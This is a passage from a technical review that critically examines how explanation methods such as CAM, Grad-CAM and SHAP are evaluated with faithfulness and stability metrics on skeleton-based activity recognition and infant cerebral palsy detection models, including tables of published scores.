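The journal version adds two actions for which PGI works better. CAM and Grad-CAM beat random attributions by a small margin on "checking time on watch", and on "clapping" at every displacement except 80 cm. They also have better PGU than random attributions on both actions. So whether PGI works for skeleton data depends on the action, much as perturbation scores for time series depend on the class.

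### A control that does not look random

The random control's lead for "jump up" at 80 cm is suspiciously large. If the joints are ordered randomly, the top K and the rest are both random sets. As K rises from 1 to 25, PGI changes sets of 1 to 25 joints, and PGU changes sets of 24 down to 0. The two areas therefore cover nearly the same set sizes. Since a probability can move by at most 1, the areas should differ by no more than 1, but the published values, 5.474 and 1.149, differ by more than 4.

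The random control evidently put influential joints first, possibly because the random seed restarted for each recording and so gave every recording the same order. If that order happened to begin with joints that matter for jumping, the control's PGI would be high and its PGU low. In that case, CAM's worse scores would not prove that it ranks joints worse than chance.

The same reasoning gives some evidence in CAM's favour. For "writing" at 80 cm, its PGI exceeds its PGU by 4.27, which is more than a random order would produce. But an 80 cm displacement produces impossible bodies, so this result may have little to do with how the network handles real bodies.

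### Stability against random attributions

The stability ratios separated CAM and Grad-CAM from random attributions for all four actions. These are the scores for the smallest displacement, where lower is better:

| Measure | Writing, CAM | Writing, random | Jump up, CAM | Jump up, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIS, position | 174 | 1,228 | 39 | 1,233 |
| RIS, velocity | 1,288 | 9,628 | 241 | 7,892 |
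| RIS, bone | 14 | 96 | 3.5 | 97 |
| RRS | 286 | 3,206 | 137 | 5,009 |
| ROS | 1.7 million | 20.7 million | 3.8 million | 93.3 million |

As in OpenXAI, this control is easy to beat because it draws new scores for every input. Its position RIS for "jump up" falls from 1,233 at 2.5 cm to 620, 312, 157, 78 and 35 with each doubling of the displacement. The ratio roughly halves each time because the change in the input grows while the change in the attribution stays about the same.

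In *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2025) take this pattern as a sign of a problem with the perturbations. They argue that instability should be lowest when nothing changes, whereas the published scores are highest for the smallest displacement. But RIS is a ratio, so a small denominator can make it large even when the attribution changes little.

CAM's position RIS for "writing" drops by a factor of 14 between 2.5 and 80 cm, while the displacement grows by a factor of 32. The attribution's relative change therefore only roughly doubles, so much of the disturbance to the map already occurs at 2.5 cm, a routine error for the camera.

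### ROS values in the millions

The study plots ROS on a scale of ten million. It traces these values to tiny changes in the predicted probability, because ROS divides by the size of that change. Suppose the probability moves from 0.999900 to 0.999901, a relative change of one millionth, while the attribution changes by 16%. The ratio is then 160,000, and the area over 24 steps of K is 3.84 million, which is close to CAM's published score for "jump up".

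As with PGI, using logits avoids most of the trouble with confident predictions. This study computes RRS from the logits, so RRS differs from ROS mainly in leaving out the final conversion to probabilities. For the same recordings and attributions, CAM's RRS for "jump up" is 137 and its ROS is 3.8 million.

ROS also separates the methods less reliably than its averages suggest. For "writing", the confidence intervals for CAM and random attributions overlap at every displacement except 2.5 cm. The study's conclusion that stability is dependable is better supported for RIS and RRS than for ROS.

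### Predicting cerebral palsy

Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, applied the same measures to a model for detecting cerebral palsy. Specialists can recognise early signs of the condition in the way an infant moves. The dataset contains videos of 557 high-risk infants, aged 9 to 18 weeks, from 13 hospitals in four countries. Software extracts a two-dimensional skeleton from each video.

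The model combines 70 graph networks, which the developers produced by training ten architectures on each of seven different parts of the data. It analyses five-second windows and takes the median of the 70 predictions. The evaluators likewise take the median of the 70 attribution scores for each joint.

The test used 160 windows, 24 from infants with cerebral palsy and 136 from infants without it. All came from infants whose diagnosis the model had predicted correctly. The evaluators perturbed each window 50 times at each K from 1 to 19, moving a joint by 1% of the infant's height.

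| Measure | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGI (high is good) | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.701 |
| PGU (low is good) | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| RIS, position (low is good) | 39.3 | 39.2 | 145.8 |
| RIS, velocity (low is good) | 3.6 million | 2.9 million | 18.6 million |
| RIS, bone (low is good) | 14.0 | 14.6 | 53.5 |
| ROS (low is good) | 26,379 | 41,401 | 100,283 |
| RRS (low is good) | 22.5 | 24.2 | 99.1 |

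CAM and Grad-CAM both beat random attributions on every measure, with p-values below 0.005. Grad-CAM was significantly more stable than CAM on velocity, and CAM was significantly more stable on bones and RRS. They did not differ significantly on PGI or PGU.

The p-values overstate the evidence. They match a t-test with about 6,000 degrees of freedom, which comes from counting each of the 160 windows 19 times per method, once for every K. But the scores for one window are closely related, since the top six joints include the top five. With one area per window, CAM's PGI is 0.782 ± 0.141 and the control's is 0.701 ± 0.130, so the intervals overlap heavily. The difference on PGU is more convincing, and the difference on RIS is beyond doubt for both position and bone. A paired test on one score per window would be a better check of PGI.

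The comparison between CAM and Grad-CAM is even weaker. Their intervals overlap on all seven measures, so the differences in stability may be due to chance.

Pellano and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for finding signs of cerebral palsy in joint velocity because its velocity RIS is lower, but that score probably doesn't measure how the attribution responds to a change in velocity. A fixed displacement leaves velocity unchanged, so the denominator probably contains only rounding error or the small constant that prevents division by zero, which would explain scores in the millions. The measure then reflects how much the attribution changes when joints shift position. In the activity study, velocity RIS is only about seven times position RIS, so the velocity stream there must have changed somewhere, perhaps where a recording ends and padding begins.

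ROS is less extreme for the full ensemble than in the activity study, but not for the ensemble's individual networks. Across one representative network per architecture, CAM's average ROS ranges from 4,888 to 18 billion. On the tenth architecture, Grad-CAM's average ROS is 3.9 trillion, about 50 times that of random attributions, although Grad-CAM is much more stable than random attributions on RIS and RRS. A few windows in which the output barely changed could be enough to produce such an average.

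### Why the faithfulness results differ

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about PGI and PGU, and their designs differ in several ways.

| | Activity recognition | Cerebral palsy |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | 25 joints in three dimensions | 19 joints in two dimensions |
| Model | One network, 60 classes | 70 networks, two classes |
| Displacement | 2.5 to 80 cm | 1% of height |
| Cases | Each action separately, including recordings the network gets wrong | Both classes together, correct predictions only |
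| Comparison with random | Scores and confidence intervals | Scores, confidence intervals and t-tests |

Confidence explains the result for "jump up", where the probability hardly moves, but not for "writing", where the average prediction gap at 2.5 cm is about 0.09, roughly twice the 0.04 in the infant study.

The size of the displacement is an unlikely cause, since 2.5 cm is about 1.5% of an adult's height. The ensemble is not the main reason either. When Pellano and colleagues tested the ten architectures separately, CAM had a significantly higher PGI than random attributions on eight of them by their t-test. On the tenth, Grad-CAM was significantly worse than random.

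The random control is a more plausible cause. Its PGI and PGU are nearly equal for the infants (0.701 and 0.695), as they should be for a random order, but are sometimes far apart in the activity study. Excluding wrong predictions may also matter. More than a third of the "writing" recordings are misclassified, and a map of the evidence for a wrong or barely preferred class may rank the joints less clearly.

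The two studies' results also conflict less than their conclusions do. On PGU, CAM scores 24% lower than random attributions for the infants and 18% lower for "writing" at 2.5 cm. On PGI, it scores 12% higher for the infants and 5% lower for "writing", but both differences are within the confidence intervals. PGU therefore distinguishes CAM from random attributions better than PGI does in both studies. The infant study doesn't report separate results for its two classes, so good results on the 136 healthy windows could hide a failure on the 24 others.

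### SHAP and changes to the network

Tempel and colleagues tested SHAP on the same infants and on three actions from NTU RGB+D 60. They objected that moving joints at random can produce unrealistic bodies, so they changed the network instead of the skeleton. In the network, each joint has a learned weight that controls how much of its own values carry over to the next layer. They set this weight almost to zero for the infants and changed it by 35% for the actions.

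They report PGI and PGU, but define them as the change in accuracy, sensitivity or specificity instead of the average change in a probability. The scores are therefore not comparable with those from the other two studies.

For the infants, the results favour SHAP. The model's sensitivity, the share of cerebral palsy cases it detects, is 0.944 before any change. Changing the ten joints that SHAP ranks as the strongest evidence for cerebral palsy lowers it to 0.372, compared with 0.612 for ten random joints.

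The results for the three actions are mixed. The table gives the network's accuracy after changes to five or ten joints.

| Action | No change | Top 5 by SHAP | Random 5 | Top 10 by SHAP | Random 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0.971 | 0.560 | 0.744 | 0.544 | 0.294 |
| Reading | 0.797 | 0.371 | 0.483 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| Put on a shoe | 0.845 | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.283 |

Changing the five joints that SHAP ranks highest lowers accuracy more than changing five random joints, as it should. But random changes do more damage from seven joints onward for "pick up" and from eight for "put on a shoe". Tempel and colleagues understate this reversal when they describe the random changes as milder at first and almost as harmful later. For "pick up", changing the ten lowest-ranked joints leaves accuracy at 0.734, so changing ten random joints does more damage than changing either the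 ten highest-ranked or the ten lowest-ranked. The damage must depend on which joints change together as well as on each joint's importance.

The results also depend on the choice of 35%. For "pick up", a change of 5% has almost no effect on accuracy, and at 25% the top ten joints have a PGI of 0.037, below the PGU of 0.041. For "reading", changing the top five joints by 20% raises the accuracy from 0.797 to 0.886. The published PGI is 0.089 because the formula takes the absolute difference, so an improvement in accuracy counts as evidence of importance.

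A more basic objection is that the modified network is no longer the one SHAP explained. The perturbation also may not hide a joint. The weights, as Tempel and colleagues define them, change only a joint's connection to itself and leave its connections to neighbouring joints at full strength, so information from a "masked" wrist could still reach the network through the elbow.

### Changing speeds and angles

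In *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed displacements with changes to the movement itself. They sped up or slowed down parts of the body, moving the joints of each limb together, or widened or narrowed the joint angles while holding bone lengths constant. These changes also tested the velocity stream, which the earlier displacements could not do.

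The team selected 493 windows with a very high predicted risk of cerebral palsy and 493 with a very low risk. For each group and method, it compared one fixed set of important joints with the remaining joints. The table gives the median predicted risk after the speed changes that affected it most.

| Windows and method | Joints ranked important | Original risk | After changing important joints | After changing the rest |
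|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, CAM | Arms and right leg | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Low risk, Grad-CAM | Right leg and hip | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| High risk, CAM | Head | 0.89 | Almost unchanged | 0.15 |
| High risk, Grad-CAM | Head, neck and shoulders | 0.89 | Almost unchanged | Below 0.20 |

Only CAM on low-risk windows gives the expected result. In high-risk windows, the joints that both methods rank as unimportant affect the prediction far more than those ranked as important. Speeding them up is enough to turn a confident prediction of cerebral palsy into a prediction of low risk. The study does not calculate PGI or PGU, but in these windows the equivalent of PGU would be much higher than the equivalent of PGI.

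Changing angles has a smaller effect in the same direction. In high-risk windows, widening the movements of the "unimportant" joints lowers the median risk to about 0.50 with either method, and changing the head barely affects it.

These results could mean the attributions are wrong, but the comparison is not quite fair. The sets have different sizes, and for high-risk windows the "unimportant" set contains all four limbs. An infant lying on its back also moves its head little, so multiplying the head's speed changes the input less. If the network relies on the head's position, this test would miss it. Pellano and colleagues acknowledge that their changes may not capture head movements well, and also suggest that the model may depend more on the limbs.

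For the low-risk rankings, the team treats a joint as important if its score for cerebral palsy is reliably low. But a score near zero could mean either that the joint is evidence of healthy movement or that the network doesn't use it.

### OpenXAI's ranking on skeletons

These studies mainly test whether the metrics transfer to skeleton data. RIS and RRS reliably separate CAM and Grad-CAM from random attributions, although random attributions are an easy control to beat. PGU usually separates them too, but PGI does so only for some actions and networks. Nishida and Ishiguro (2026), in *Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition*, give some support to measuring faithfulness on skeletons with a different form of perturbation. They masked whole body parts in the input to a model that recognises acted emotions, and its performance fell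 when they masked the parts ranked important. However, the model scored only about 30% on a measure where guessing gives about 8%, and masking a body part can itself distort the skeleton.

The studies provide almost no evidence on whether rankings transfer, because CAM and Grad-CAM are not among the six methods that OpenXAI ranks. The two methods are also too similar for an informative comparison, since in a network like EfficientGCN their maps differ only by a constant factor, as their identical PGI scores confirm.

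Where the two methods differ, their order depends on the network, even when the infants are the same. On the ninth architecture in the infant study, Grad-CAM does better than CAM on position RIS (26.4 against 37.0), PGI and PGU. On the tenth, CAM does better on position RIS (35.6 against 53.9) and PGU.

OpenXAI includes SHAP, but Tempel and colleagues' SHAP study compares it only with random choices. In *Choose Your Explanation*, Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024) compare SHAP with Grad-CAM on the same two datasets. They conclude that the methods complement each other because SHAP gives more detail about the input features and Grad-CAM is faster. Neither study compares two methods from OpenXAI's ranking.

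A real test would run the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME and SHAP on the same skeleton networks. The four gradient-based methods need only the network's gradients, but LIME is harder to adapt. Tempel, Groos and colleagues point out that random changes to joint coordinates easily produce movements no human body could make.
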